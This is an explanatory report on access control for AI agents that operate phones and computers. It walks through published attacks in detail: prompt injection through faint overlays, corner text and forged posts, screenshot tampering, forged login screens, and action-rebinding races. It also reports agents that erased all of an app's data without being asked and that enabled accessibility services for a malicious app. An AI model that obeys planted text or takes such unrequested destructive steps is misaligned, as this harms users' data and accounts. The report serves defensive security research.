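# Access control for AI agents based on what they perceive as well as what they are permitted to do

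## How agents see and act, and how operating systems limit programs

Perception-aware access control is a family of security controls for AI agents that operate phones, browsers and computers. An agent here means an AI model that carries out a task by repeatedly observing a system and acting on it. Ordinary access control checks whether a program holds a permission, a standing grant that lets it use a resource such as the contacts list, file storage or the camera. Perception-aware controls check permissions and also consider what the agent has observed, where that content came from, whether it is genuine and how old it is. These extra checks matter because an agent chooses its actions based on what it sees, so even with valid permissions it can still do harm if its view of the system is false, partly hidden or out of date.

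Agents of this kind already run on consumer phones. In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026) announced a beta feature for Google's assistant Gemini. The user holds down the power button and states a task, and Gemini carries it out in the phone's apps. At launch, the feature covered selected food delivery, grocery and rideshare apps in the United States and Korea, on the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones. The user can watch the work and take over at any point, and Google designed Gemini to alert the user before a sensitive step such as a purchase.

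The rest of this report uses a version of one of McCullough's examples, repeating the last grocery purchase. A user asks a phone assistant to reorder last week's groceries. The phone has a grocery app, a bank app, a messaging app, and a notes app that the user installed yesterday from an unfamiliar developer. The order needs only the grocery app, but all four apps share one screen and some storage, and the assistant can look at any of them.

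### The observe, decide, act loop

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of the field, write the agent as a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action:

π(a_t | h_t, o_t, g, c)

At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, updates its internal state h_t (roughly, its record of the task so far) and produces an action a_t, given the user's goal g and constraints c. In the example, g is the reorder and c might be a spending limit. The observation is always partial, and it can be out of date by the time the agent receives it. Windows change by themselves, a permission prompt can appear after the agent has formed its plan, and the agent may not see a tool's state until it calls the tool.

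*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle common to open-source phone agents, which run on a PC connected to the phone. The user types a task, and the agent's software requests a screenshot, which the phone captures and sends. The software draws numbered boxes around the buttons and text fields, then passes the marked-up image, the task and the history of earlier actions to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model returns a structured decision, such as "tap element 3". The software translates this into a device command, and the phone executes it. The cycle then repeats with a screenshot of the changed display until the model signals that the task is complete, an error blocks all progress, or the agent reaches its maximum number of rounds.

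An agent might need ten rounds to reorder groceries, including opening the app, finding the order history, picking last week's order, pressing "Reorder", checking the basket and paying. Each round uses a new screenshot, and some time passes between capturing the screen and delivering the action. The phone's state can change during this interval, called the observation-to-action gap.

Although the formula lists the goal g and the observation o_t as separate inputs, the model receives both in one request, as text and images. That format does not force the model to treat the user's words as instructions and the words on the screen only as information.

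### Perception channels and the delivery of actions

A perception channel is any route by which information reaches the agent. Screenshots are the most general channel, since every app draws something on the display. They are also the least explicit, because the model has to work out from pixels which shapes are buttons and what they do. Chen and colleagues note that success then depends on text recognition, scale and how well the model handles small targets.

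The accessibility tree is a structured description of what is on the screen, which operating systems provide for screen readers and similar tools. Android's *Create an accessibility service* describes an accessibility service as an app that runs in the background and, if its configuration requests the ability, retrieves the content of other apps' windows. Each button, list or piece of text appears as a node with properties such as its label and whether it is clickable or ticked. An agent reading this tree can find a clickable item called "Reorder" without interpreting a picture.

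In a browser, the page's text and structure serve a similar purpose. Agents also read files, such as a saved receipt, and tool results, which are what a search function or another program returns when the agent calls it. Many systems combine several channels, but of the five phone agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, four relied on screenshots alone and only MobA paired screenshots with the layout structure.

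All of these channels carry what Chen and colleagues call mixed-trust input. One observation can contain the user's own words, harmless interface text, a retrieved document and a deceptive message. For example, a single screenshot can show the user's order history, a chat notification and a line from the new notes app, each written by a different party.

Actions travel back by three main routes, and they differ in how much they reveal to anything that might want to check them.

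| Route | What the phone receives when the agent reorders | What that command reveals by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | A tap at (450, 320) | A position |
| Named element | A click on the node labelled "Reorder" | The element and its label |
| Function call | A call to a reorder function, with an order number | The operation and its arguments |

On Android, an accessibility service can use either of the first two methods. One call sends a gesture to a position on the screen, and another performs an action on a chosen node. Function calls need the app's cooperation. Android's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes a system for Android 16 and later in which developers declare functions such as "create note", the operating system indexes them, and an agent with a particular permission can find and run them. In May 2026 the connection to Gemini was still in private preview with trusted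 testers. McCullough presents screen operation as the way to reach apps without this integration, so agents are likely to need both screen operation and function calls for some time.

Chen and colleagues point out that low-level taps and keystrokes work almost anywhere, but a small error in position or timing causes a wrong click. A function call or shell command is easier to log and inspect, but a single mistaken call can carry much wider authority over files, networks or processes.

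The routes an agent can use depend largely on who made it. Preinstalled assistants come from the device or system maker and have privileged access. Zhang and colleagues give Samsung's Bixby and Xiaomi's XiaoAi as examples. Third-party agents come from outside developers and must use interfaces that exist for other purposes. The ones Zhang and colleagues studied control the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for software developers, and work only after the user switches on debugging.

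### Sandboxes, permissions and the reference monitor

Android's protection against a bad app starts with isolation. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, the system gives each app its own user ID and its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps the processes apart with the same mechanisms that Unix machines have used for decades to separate human users. By default, a notes app cannot read a bank app's data or dial the phone. To escape these limits, it would generally have to compromise the kernel. Later releases strengthened this isolation. Android 8.0 restricted which requests an app may make of the kernel, Android 9 gave apps built for that version or later individual mandatory-access-control sandboxes, and Android 10 reduced what an app can see of the shared file system.

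Permissions are controlled exceptions to the limits an operating system places on programs. Android sorts them by how much they expose. It grants install-time permissions automatically when the user installs the app. One sub-type, signature permissions, is only for apps signed with the same certificate as the app or operating system that defines the permission. Runtime permissions cover things like location, contacts, microphone and camera, and require the user to accept a prompt. Special permissions protect particularly powerful operations, such as drawing over other apps.

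*Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) traces how Android's permission scheme developed over years from all-or-nothing access to a system in which users choose which sensitive resources an app gets. The scheme is guided by least privilege, the principle that a program should run with only the privileges its function requires. This principle is workable for a torch app but much harder to apply to an assistant, whose function is whatever the user asks next. Today's reorder needs the grocery app, and tomorrow's request may need the banking app.

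Somebody also has to make sure that the checks actually happen. The standard account comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the concept of a reference monitor. Picture a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each object (a file, a device, another program). Each cell lists what that subject may do to that object, such as read, write or execute. The reference monitor checks every access against the table. Anderson required three things of the mechanism that implements it:

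- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

On the commercial Honeywell machine that Anderson examined, hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But when a program needed input or output, it called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so memory access was not always checked. Treating the supervisor as the checking mechanism did not solve the problem, because the supervisor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test exhaustively.

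Android also requires multi-party consent, which means an action goes ahead only if the user, the developer and the platform all agree (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019, *The Android Platform Security Model*). For example, when a user shares a photo between two apps, the source app has to offer the photo, the user has to pick the destination, the destination app has to accept it, and the platform passes across only that photo.

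An agent that works through the screen bypasses the developer's control over what an app shares. If it reads a message in one app and types the contents into another, the first app never offered anything for sharing, and the platform handled only a screen capture and some keystrokes. Mayrhofer and colleagues list reading another app's interface and injecting input into it among the threats that Android must guard against, but a phone agent does both by design. AppFunctions restore some control by letting developers decide which functions to expose, but they cover only the apps that have adopted them.

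### Hardy's confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses authority it legitimately holds. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to write its debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered that name. Because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

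Every check in the story worked as specified. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence for its directory, and could not specify which one to use for each file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and by then the rules for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise their holder to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records has no capability for them to give.

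The grocery assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the user's authority over the grocery, bank and messaging apps, and it reads text that other people wrote. Prompt injection is planting text or images for an agent to read so that it follows an attacker's instructions. For example, the notes app might display a line, worded as a system notice, that tells any assistant to approve a pending bank transfer. The notes app has no permission over the bank app, and the sandbox still separates them, but if the assistant obeys, the notes app has caused the transfer to be approved.

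Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that Android, unlike traditional desktop systems, does not treat an app as a fully authorised agent of the user. One benefit, they write, is that nobody can trick the user into letting an app reach data that other apps control. An assistant that works across apps is an exception to this design, which makes it an obvious target for attackers.

Harmless uses have the same structure. In one AppFunctions example, the user asks the assistant to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. Lisa's text then determines what goes on the list, as the user intends. A rule against letting other people's text influence actions would block useful requests like this one.

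Capabilities help less here than in the Tymshare case, where the compiler's user could specify the exact file. The grocery user says "last week's groceries", and the assistant has to work out which order that is and which button repeats it. It chooses the target based on what it perceives, which other parties can influence.

### Why a permission check cannot judge a click

Suppose the assistant sends a click at (450, 320). That point may hold the "Reorder" button if the grocery app is in front, or "Confirm transfer" if the bank app has just come forward. The command and the permission to send taps are the same in both cases. The central point of *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) about agents that work by clicking is that access control cannot interpret click(450, 320) without the screenshot.

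Even a reference monitor that was tamper-proof, checked every tap and was small enough to test in full would still approve the transfer. Anderson's table has a cell for "assistant may send input to the screen" but none for "assistant may confirm this payment", because the operating system receives a touch at a position, and the app that drew the button determines what the touch means.

Liu and colleagues call the resulting failure a visual confused deputy event. The model perceives the screen as s′ and chooses an action a = f(s′), intending to act on the element e_perceived. The action's coordinates land on e_actual, an element on the real display. The event occurs whenever the two elements differ. This definition covers misreadings, doctored screenshots and screens that changed before the model acted, so it doesn't require an attacker. Unlike the compiler in Hardy's story, which wrote to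 the file it had been told to write to, the agent can be wrong about which object it is acting on.

The other two routes for actions reduce the problem but do not solve it. When an agent clicks a named element, a checker can read the target's label, "Reorder", but the app that drew the element also wrote the label. A function call includes its operation and arguments, so a checker could refuse any payment above a limit, but it could not determine whether the order number in the call came from the grocery app's history or from a line in the notes app.

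### Four questions that permissions leave open

Zhang and colleagues, writing in July 2026, called for "perception-aware security models on multi-tenant platforms". A multi-tenant platform runs software from many independent parties on shared resources. A phone is one example, since it may hold apps from a bank, a messaging company and an unknown developer. Zhang and colleagues count incomplete isolation between tenants among the root causes of the weaknesses they found. One app can draw an overlay, a window on top of another app's; several apps can reach the same shared storage; and an accessibility service can observe them all. A person glancing at the phone may come to little harm from such sharing, but an agent that assumes the screen accurately shows the phone's state is far more exposed.

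In addition to ordinary permissions, perception-aware control therefore checks whether the agent may see a piece of information, where the information came from, whether it is authentic and current, and what the agent may do based on it.

The assistant doesn't need to see the user's bank balance or private messages to place the grocery order, and it can't leak or be misled by information it never receives. Access control can also release only part of the information requested. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company agent that two people ask for the same quarterly report. The agent gives a senior manager the figures, but gives a junior analyst an overview that omits the figures and masks the client names.

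An agent should treat the same words differently depending on their source. "Add two cartons of milk" is an instruction when the user says it, a suggestion when a housemate sends it as a message, and suspect when it appears in the new notes app. When text from all these sources is combined in a single screenshot, the agent can only guess who wrote each piece from how it looks.

Whether a screen image is genuine is a separate question from whether it is up to date. Another app can display a fake copy of the grocery app's checkout page right now, while a genuine screenshot from three seconds ago may show a basket or a price that has since changed.

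Combining perception with permission means deciding which actions an observation may lead to. A message about milk may reasonably lead the assistant to adjust the basket, but it should not be able to trigger a bank transfer. Making this decision requires some understanding of the task, and proposals differ on which part of the system should provide it. Li and colleagues want access control to become part of the agent's own reasoning, run by a dedicated engine insulated from the main model, because they consider that model too easy to manipulate. They outline an engine that combines neural components with formal logic, but do not build or test it. Their design also makes Anderson's third requirement hard to meet, since a component that can judge context is hard to keep small enough to test completely.

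## How an agent can be misled about what is on the screen

An agent's view of the screen can differ from what is actually there for three reasons. The model can misread an accurate screenshot. Someone can hide or forge content so that the model receives a false or misleading view. The screen can also change after the phone captures it and before the agent's tap arrives.

These causes match the ones Liu and colleagues list for the visual confused deputy, except that their second cause covers only tampering with the screenshot. When this happens, the model acts on a perceived screen s′, and its click lands on e_actual instead of the intended element e_perceived.

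Adding times to this definition distinguishes the three causes. S(T_o) is the real display when the phone captures it, and S(T_a) is the display when the tap lands. In a misreading, s′ matches S(T_o), but the model still picks the wrong point. In tampering, s′ differs from S(T_o). In a race, s′ matches S(T_o), but the display changes before the tap lands, so S(T_a) differs from S(T_o).

The definition covers mistakes about the target, but an agent can also be misled without making one. Suppose someone plants a faint line of text that leads the grocery assistant to open the bank app and approve a transfer. The assistant means to press "Confirm transfer" and does, so e_perceived equals e_actual, but it has served the person who planted the text. This is Hardy's original confused deputy problem, and a check that only compares the intended button with the actual one would not catch it.

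### Misreading an accurate screenshot

Researchers call the task of finding the right point on a screenshot "grounding". ScreenSpot-Pro, a common and difficult test of grounding, has 1,581 tasks on screenshots of professional desktop software, and each target fills less than 0.1% of the screen. Liu and colleagues relied on results from 2025 when they described misreading as the dominant cause in March 2026. In those results, the best specialist model they cited scored 43.6% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.8%.

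Those figures are now out of date. *Section 6*, an online summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 79.5% from the screenshot alone and 92.8% with Python tools. A table of published results in *MHVF* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 87.9% when the software crops the screenshot in stages around the likely target. Smaller models have improved too, and *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 76.0% for its own.

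Small icons account for much of the remaining difficulty, since they have no text to match against the instruction. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) tests a method that has a model examine selected parts of the screen more closely. With the open model Qwen3-VL, the method raised accuracy on icons from 35.8% to 67.9% in office software and from 14.1% to 40.6% in computer-aided design software. The paper's best overall score on UI-Vision, another benchmark, is only 44.7%.

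A grocery app with large labelled buttons is an easier case, closer to the older benchmark ScreenSpot-V2, on which GroundAnything scores 95.6%. *GroundingPI* (2026) cautions that near-ceiling scores on that benchmark do not mean grounding is solved. Small error rates also add up. If an agent hit the right element 95.6% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get ten taps in a row right about 64% of the time. Many misses would do no harm, because they land on blank space and the agent looks again before its next step. A miss that lands on "Pay" could do harm, but grounding scores do not separate it from a harmless one.

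An average score can also hide weak spots. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed the same target icons at 1,600 grid positions on high-resolution screenshots, 48,000 placements in all, and asked five open models to click them. Every model had "blind zones", regions of the screen where its accuracy dropped although the icon and the instruction stayed the same. To check that the zones mattered on real interfaces, the team shifted ScreenSpot-Pro images to move targets across a zone's boundary. Moving a target into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on average, and moving one out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that did not cross a boundary changed accuracy by less than one point.

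A larger model did not necessarily have smaller blind zones. Accuracy was below 80% on 8% of the grid for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, but on 46% for the 32-billion-parameter version. When Li, Sun and colleagues removed all training examples from one region, accuracy fell, which showed that gaps in training data can create blind zones. Resizing a window or scrolling a page may move a button that an agent reliably finds into one of these zones.

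The share of task failures caused by misreading is harder to establish. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals within desktop tasks and found that click mistakes were still an important type of failure. Claude Opus 5, one of the best performers, scored 75.7%. But *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures and found more errors in planning and checking results than in execution and grounding. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) attributes a disproportionate share of failures to a small set of complex, rarely used interactions. Misreading is therefore probably no longer the main problem on ordinary screens, though it remains a problem on dense or unusual interfaces.

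Better grounding does little against the other two causes. A model that locates buttons perfectly can still tap a forged button, or tap where a button used to be after the screen has changed.

### Hidden text and altered screenshots

Zhang and colleagues tried to deceive five open-source phone agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They assumed the user had installed a malicious app, much like the unfamiliar notes app in the grocery example. They built seven attacks into one test app and ran each 20 times per agent.

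| What the malicious app did | Permission it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drew faint text over the screen | Overlay | Six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials |
| Placed text behind the display's rounded corners | Overlay | All five agents read it |
| Showed a forged login screen | Accessibility | 20 of 20 on all five agents |
| Altered the saved screenshot | Storage | 19 or 20 of 20 on four agents |
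| Intercepted text sent to the keyboard | None | 20 of 20 on three agents |
| Read typed text through an accessibility service | Accessibility | 20 of 20 on all five agents |
| Caused a command to run on the connected PC | Depends on how the text reached the agent | 20 of 20 on four agents |

The two attacks on typed text steal what the agent enters but do not change what it sees on the screen. The faint text, the corner text and the altered screenshot give the model something that a person looking at the phone does not see, while the forged login screen is visible to both the model and the person.

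The faint-text attack overlays almost transparent text on the screen. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people have trouble seeing text below roughly 5% opacity, but the model receives exact pixel values. They tested opacities from 2% to 20% on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Four of the six read the text in every trial. The lowest result was 18 of 20 trials, for the small model AutoGLM-Phone at 2%. Only the 2% and 5% results are relevant to text that people have trouble seeing, because the other opacities are above that threshold.

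This trial measured whether the models could extract a harmless phrase, "This is a line of text", from the overlay. The corner trial used an actual command, but it also counted a success when the agent recognised the words. A model may read a planted instruction and still disregard it, so neither result gives the rate at which agents obey hidden text.

In a case study in the paper, AppAgent obeyed the attacker while carrying out a task to send a message to a contact. A faint overlay that looked like a system notice first made it wait before taking its next screenshot. An altered screenshot then led it to type text that the connected PC ran as a command. This shows that the whole attack can work, but the case study covers only one agent and does not measure how often agents comply.

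An attacker can hide text from the user in the corners of the screen because a screenshot is a full rectangle, while a modern phone display has curved edges or a camera cutout. The phone still draws the pixels hidden by these features, and they appear in the screenshot. On a Pixel 4, one such strip is about 78 pixels wide, enough for a short phrase. An attacker can also hide text in an image's colours, since people notice changes in brightness much more readily than small changes in colour. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could send such an image through a messaging app and reach an agent without needing a malicious app on the phone.

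Whether an attacker can alter a screenshot depends on how the agent collects it. Four of the five agents have the phone save the image to shared storage and then copy it to the PC. Zhang and colleagues measured a delay of 50 to 500 milliseconds between those steps, averaging about 210. An app with storage permission can change the file during that delay, so the agent reasons about a screen that was never displayed. The attack failed against MobA, which sends the image straight to the PC without saving a file. Developers can therefore remove this weakness by changing how the agent collects screenshots.

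Liu and colleagues consider a more powerful attacker who has compromised the software that runs the agent. In their ScreenSwap demonstration, that software swaps the images of two buttons on a security dashboard before passing the screenshot to the model. The screenshot then shows "Acknowledge Alert" where the real display has "Admin: Reset Credentials". They ran the demonstration without a model, by clicking where a deceived model would click, and the credential-reset dialog opened. The result therefore assumes that a model would accept the altered image. This is plausible because both buttons are genuine pixels from the same screen and the swap leaves no visible trace.

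An attacker who controls that software could also send the harmful click directly, without deceiving the model, but the swap helps conceal the attack. The log would contain a sensible decision, a matching screenshot and an ordinary click, and an investigator could detect the swap only by comparing the log with an independent capture of the display.

### Forged screens and the permissions behind them

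In the forged login screen attack, the malicious app waits until the user's messaging app opens, then covers it with an imitation. Zhang and colleagues told each agent to log in to WeChat, a messaging and payment app, and counted the attack as successful if the agent tried to enter the credentials into the imitation. Every agent did so in all 20 trials.

The screenshot in this attack accurately shows the forged window, but the agent is wrong about which software drew it. A suspicious person might wonder why an app is asking for a password again, or open the list of recent apps to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that Android gives third-party agents no trusted indicator for telling a genuine system dialog from an imitation. A more capable model might be more suspicious of an unexpected login request, but if the copy is good enough, the model can't tell from the pixels which software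 drew it.

The test app used an accessibility service to detect that WeChat had opened. The same service can read text typed into other apps, including passwords, and Zhang and colleagues' own credential-reading attack uses it this way. An attacker with accessibility access could therefore steal the password without forging a screen. The forged login is good evidence that agents accept imitation screens, but weaker evidence that forging one gives this attacker much new power.

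The paper's broader claim that a malicious app can hijack agents and run arbitrary commands "even without any privilege permissions" calls for similar caution. Of the attacks it lists, only intercepting keyboard text needs no permission, and that attack eavesdrops without steering the agent. The case study that reached the PC used both overlay and storage permissions. Users grant such permissions to apps that pose as utilities, so the attacks are realistic, but most of them still require the user to approve Android's permission prompts.

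The tests also covered only third-party agents, and preinstalled assistants may have other defences. Zhang and colleagues present their trials as evidence that the attacks are feasible but do not estimate how common such attacks would be in practice.

### False content that anyone can post

An attacker may not need an app on the phone to mislead an agent. Shopping listings, social media posts and messages put strangers' text on the screen, and an agent has to read it to do its job. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how far such content misleads phone agents, assuming an attacker who can publish text through ordinary channels but cannot change the app or the operating system.

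The team built a tool that replaces text in the parts of an app that outsiders can normally fill. It changes both the screenshot and the structured description of the interface, so the false text looks like native content in each. They ran seven agents on 58 live tasks in eight apps and assembled another 840 single-step tasks from screenshots of 14 commercial apps. They generated more than 3,000 attack scenarios across the two sets.

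The live tasks varied in how closely the false text fitted the agent's work. A bare instruction such as "Click here!" misled the agents in 9.8% of cases on average. Adding the purpose of the task to the instruction raised the rate to 24.8%. Text written by people for the specific situation, some of it imitating app or system notices, raised it to 28.8%. An attacker could thus get most of the effect from a simple template, without writing a new deception for each task.

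The success rate also depended on what the text was meant to make the agent do. With the human-written text, attempts to make the agent stop its task early succeeded 43.1% of the time, attempts to provoke a click 34.9%, and attempts to make it leave the app 8.5%. Stopping early is often only a nuisance, and the clicks in this experiment were harmless, but a false notice can still cause damage. In one of the team's examples, an agent had to delete a single recipe, and the planted text falsely described the task as infeasible. The agent concluded that the app was broken. Without being asked to, it opened the system settings and erased all the app's data, which deleted every recipe.

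In the single-step tests, agents were misled more often when they read both the screenshot and the interface description than when they read the description alone. False text misled GPT-4o in 29.2% of cases with the description alone and in 44.2% with both. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant model tested, the rates were 16.3% and 23.2%. Adding the screenshot generally improved accuracy when there was no attack. Under attack, it could not serve as an independent check because it contained the same false text as the description.

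These rates describe models from early 2025, and even in a clean environment the agents completed only 25.9% of the live tasks on average. Today's rates could be quite different, but the problem has the same structure. The false text is really on the screen, the app displays it as designed, and the agent presses the button it means to press. Perfect screenshots and perfect grounding would not help, because the agent's error is to give a stranger's words more authority than they deserve.

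### A screen that changes before the tap arrives

An agent can also read a genuine screen correctly, make a sensible decision and still press the wrong button. Suppose a phone call arrives while the grocery assistant is deciding to tap "Send" in a message. The call screen replaces the message, and the tap may answer the call instead, because the agent's command specifies a screen position but not an app.

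Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, show how an app can cause such a change on purpose, an attack they call action rebinding. If T_o is the time of the agent's observation, T_a the time of its action and T_trans the time at which another app comes to the front, the attack requires

T_o < T_trans < T_a.

In one example, a user asks an agent to write a note. A malicious notes app shows an ordinary button for creating one, and the agent captures the screen and decides to tap it. Before the agent taps, the notes app brings up a shopping app whose "Purchase" button is in the same position, so the tap buys something. The screenshot was genuine and contained no malicious instruction, and the agent reasoned about it correctly.

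Android lets one app open another by design, so the attack needs no overlay, storage or accessibility permission. Malware scanners flagged little in the malicious app, partly because it never makes the purchase itself. The attacker needs to know roughly where the target button appears and how long the agent usually takes to choose an action. Qian and colleagues assume the attacker measures both beforehand on a similar device.

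The agents they tested left ample time for the switch. Across the five agents with reported timings, the average interval between observation and action ranged from 4.18 seconds (AutoGLM) to 15.43 seconds (Mobile-Agent-v3), many times longer than the delay of up to half a second that Zhang and colleagues' screenshot tampering relied on. Each agent's interval was also fairly stable from task to task, which helps an attacker who has to time the switch in advance. A faster model would shorten the interval but not eliminate it, because any agent that observes before it acts has some delay between the two.

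Qian and colleagues tried the attack on six open-source agents and 15 tasks, including sending a text message, granting access to photos, making an online purchase and deleting files. Attempts to redirect a single action succeeded every time on all six agents. Results varied more when a task required several steps, but each agent completed at least 10 of the 15 tasks for the attacker.

### Why confirmation screens and recovery did not stop it

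Many dangerous operations require confirmation, so the agent sees the screen again and can notice that it is in the wrong app. Qian and colleagues tested whether this helped by showing agents a dialog asking whether to delete the selected files. When the malicious app's preceding screen had nothing to do with deletion, the agents accepted the dialog in only 1 of 60 trials.

The result changed when the malicious app first gave an innocent explanation for the dialog, on a screen saying that storage was full and cached files needed deleting. Agents then accepted the dialog in 34 of 60 trials, ranging from 3 of 10 for the most cautious agents to 10 of 10 for AutoGLM. The paper's introduction describes this as a rise from 0% to 100%, but only AutoGLM reached 100%. Even so, the test shows that a confirmation dialog protects the user only as well as the agent understands why the dialog appeared.

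AutoGLM had a full score in this test, but in the 15-task evaluation of complete attacks it failed to uninstall an app or delete all files. In the deletion task, a notification used in the attack happened to cover the "Delete" button. A multi-step attack succeeds only if the positions, the timing and the agent's behaviour all match what the attack requires.

The longer attacks were possible because agents have routines for recovering from pop-ups, failed taps and other interruptions. After a redirected tap, the agent sees that it is in an unexpected app and returns to the one the user named, which is the malicious app. That app can then show a new harmless-looking button, positioned for the next step of the attack. Android keeps the target app as the agent left it, including any open dialog, so the next redirected tap can continue from there.

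In repeated trials, three of the five agents tested for this always returned to the malicious app. The other two, mobile-use and AutoGLM, returned 45.7% of the time. They tended to press the back button, which did not always lead to the right place. Qian and colleagues could often overcome this with a notification that the agent took for a way back. AppAgent, which chooses its targets from the interface description, could not tap such notifications reliably and failed five of the multi-step tasks. This limitation, rather than any awareness of the attack, made it relatively safe.

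Qian and colleagues found that restricting the agent to a list of approved apps, a seemingly obvious remedy, could help the attacker. When the agent noticed an app outside its list, it treated this as an error and took the most direct route back, often by relaunching the malicious app. It spent less effort working out what had happened, and its behaviour became more predictable. They illustrate this with an agent's record of its reasoning but do not compare success rates with and without the restriction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

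The restriction failed because it governed only the agent's plans, and the agent had never planned to use the shopping app. It did not control where the agent's taps landed, as an operating system would if it refused to deliver taps to unlisted apps. A safety check that makes the agent think longer before acting can make this problem worse, because it gives the screen more time to change. Such a check helps only if something also confirms, just before the tap, that the screen is still the one the agent examined.

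The attack works only if the user asks the agent to do something in the malicious app and the target app keeps its state while in the background. A person watching the phone would also see apps changing unexpectedly, but Qian and colleagues suggest that an app could use motion sensors or the regularity of taps to guess when an agent is working unattended. Their evaluation covered open-source agents and mostly used one model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, so it does not show how commercial assistants with closer access to the operating system would behave.

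Their results also make it less reassuring that Zhang and colleagues' attacks mostly need permissions. One redirected tap could grant permissions, including access to the photo album. Android puts the switch for accessibility services deep in its settings so that users do not enable one by accident. But when the malicious app opened the accessibility settings page, agents often carried out the remaining steps themselves, reasoning that the app needed the service to work properly. An app that starts with no dangerous permissions may therefore be able to obtain them through the agent, including accessibility access, which lets it read everything the user types.

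## Checking apps and add-ons before they are installed

Many of the attacks described so far begin with something the user installs, such as the unfamiliar notes app on the grocery user's phone. The earliest chance to stop such an attack is vetting, in which an app store examines an app before anyone downloads it.

### What a store examines

App stores begin their review with what the developer declares. According to Google's *Preview*, a summary of the Play store's rules on sensitive permissions, an app may request only the permissions it needs for features that its store listing promotes. To read text messages, an app must be the phone's default messaging app or assistant, and apps that request access to all shared files must pass a separate review. Developers who use an accessibility service must explain why and supply a video of the app. A store can also verify the developer's identity,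 which makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name.

These rules are directly relevant to the attacks that Zhang and colleagues built, because most of them needed overlay, storage or accessibility permission. The developer of a notes app would struggle to justify requesting all three. Zhang and colleagues accept that people who install only from carefully vetted stores face less risk.

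Reviewers can also examine the app's code and behaviour. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main techniques. Static analysis examines the code without running it and can cover every path through the program, including one that sends the user's contacts to a remote server, but it often raises false alarms. Dynamic analysis runs the app in a controlled environment and records its network traffic, requests to the operating system and memory use. It can catch code the app downloads only after starting, but it misses anything the test run does not trigger. Analysts often combine the two, using static analysis to find a suspicious path and a test run to check whether the app follows it.

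Both techniques are getting harder to apply. Use of obfuscation, which disguises code, grew by 13% on Google Play over a decade, and many apps can detect that they are running on an emulator, a simulated phone that testers use.

All these checks depend on a harmful app showing signs of harm in its own permissions, code, network traffic or history. It is reasonable to expect such signs as long as the app has to do the harm itself.

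### A harmful app that scanners passed

Qian and colleagues tested this assumption by submitting the notes app from their action-rebinding attack to four analysis services. The app brings another app to the front just before the agent's tap lands. None of the 67 antivirus engines on VirusTotal or the 48 on VirSCAN flagged the notes app. Hybrid Analysis rated it clean but marked the code that opens the text-messaging app as suspicious. MobSF rated that code as low risk and labelled the app's request to send notifications as dangerous.

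The scanners had little to detect, since legitimate apps also open other apps, for example to show a map or take a payment. The notes app opens a shop at an odd moment, which is harmful only when it makes an agent tap something it didn't mean to tap. Examining the app alone therefore does not reveal the harm.

Qian and colleagues add that an attacker could avoid the messaging warning by targeting an ordinary third-party app, and could make the notification request look natural by choosing a type of app that needs notifications.

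The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, however. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) explain in *ClawHub Security Signals* that VirusTotal's engines look mainly for known malware and bad reputations. A newly written app matches no known malware and has no bad reputation. The mild warnings from the other two services are more informative, because those services detected the relevant behaviour and rated it minor. Qian and colleagues tested the app with malware scanners but did not submit it to Google Play, so it is unknown whether Google's own review would have rejected it.

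A scanner could look for code that waits and then opens another app without a tap from the user. Since some legitimate apps do this too, a reviewer would still need to know whether the delay was timed to an agent's behavior.

### Google Play's rule on autonomous apps

Google also restricts which apps may act as agents. Since 28 January 2026, its Play policy has explicitly barred apps from using the Accessibility API, the interface behind accessibility services, to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Google described this as clarifying existing rules. It said it was concerned that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge or consent.

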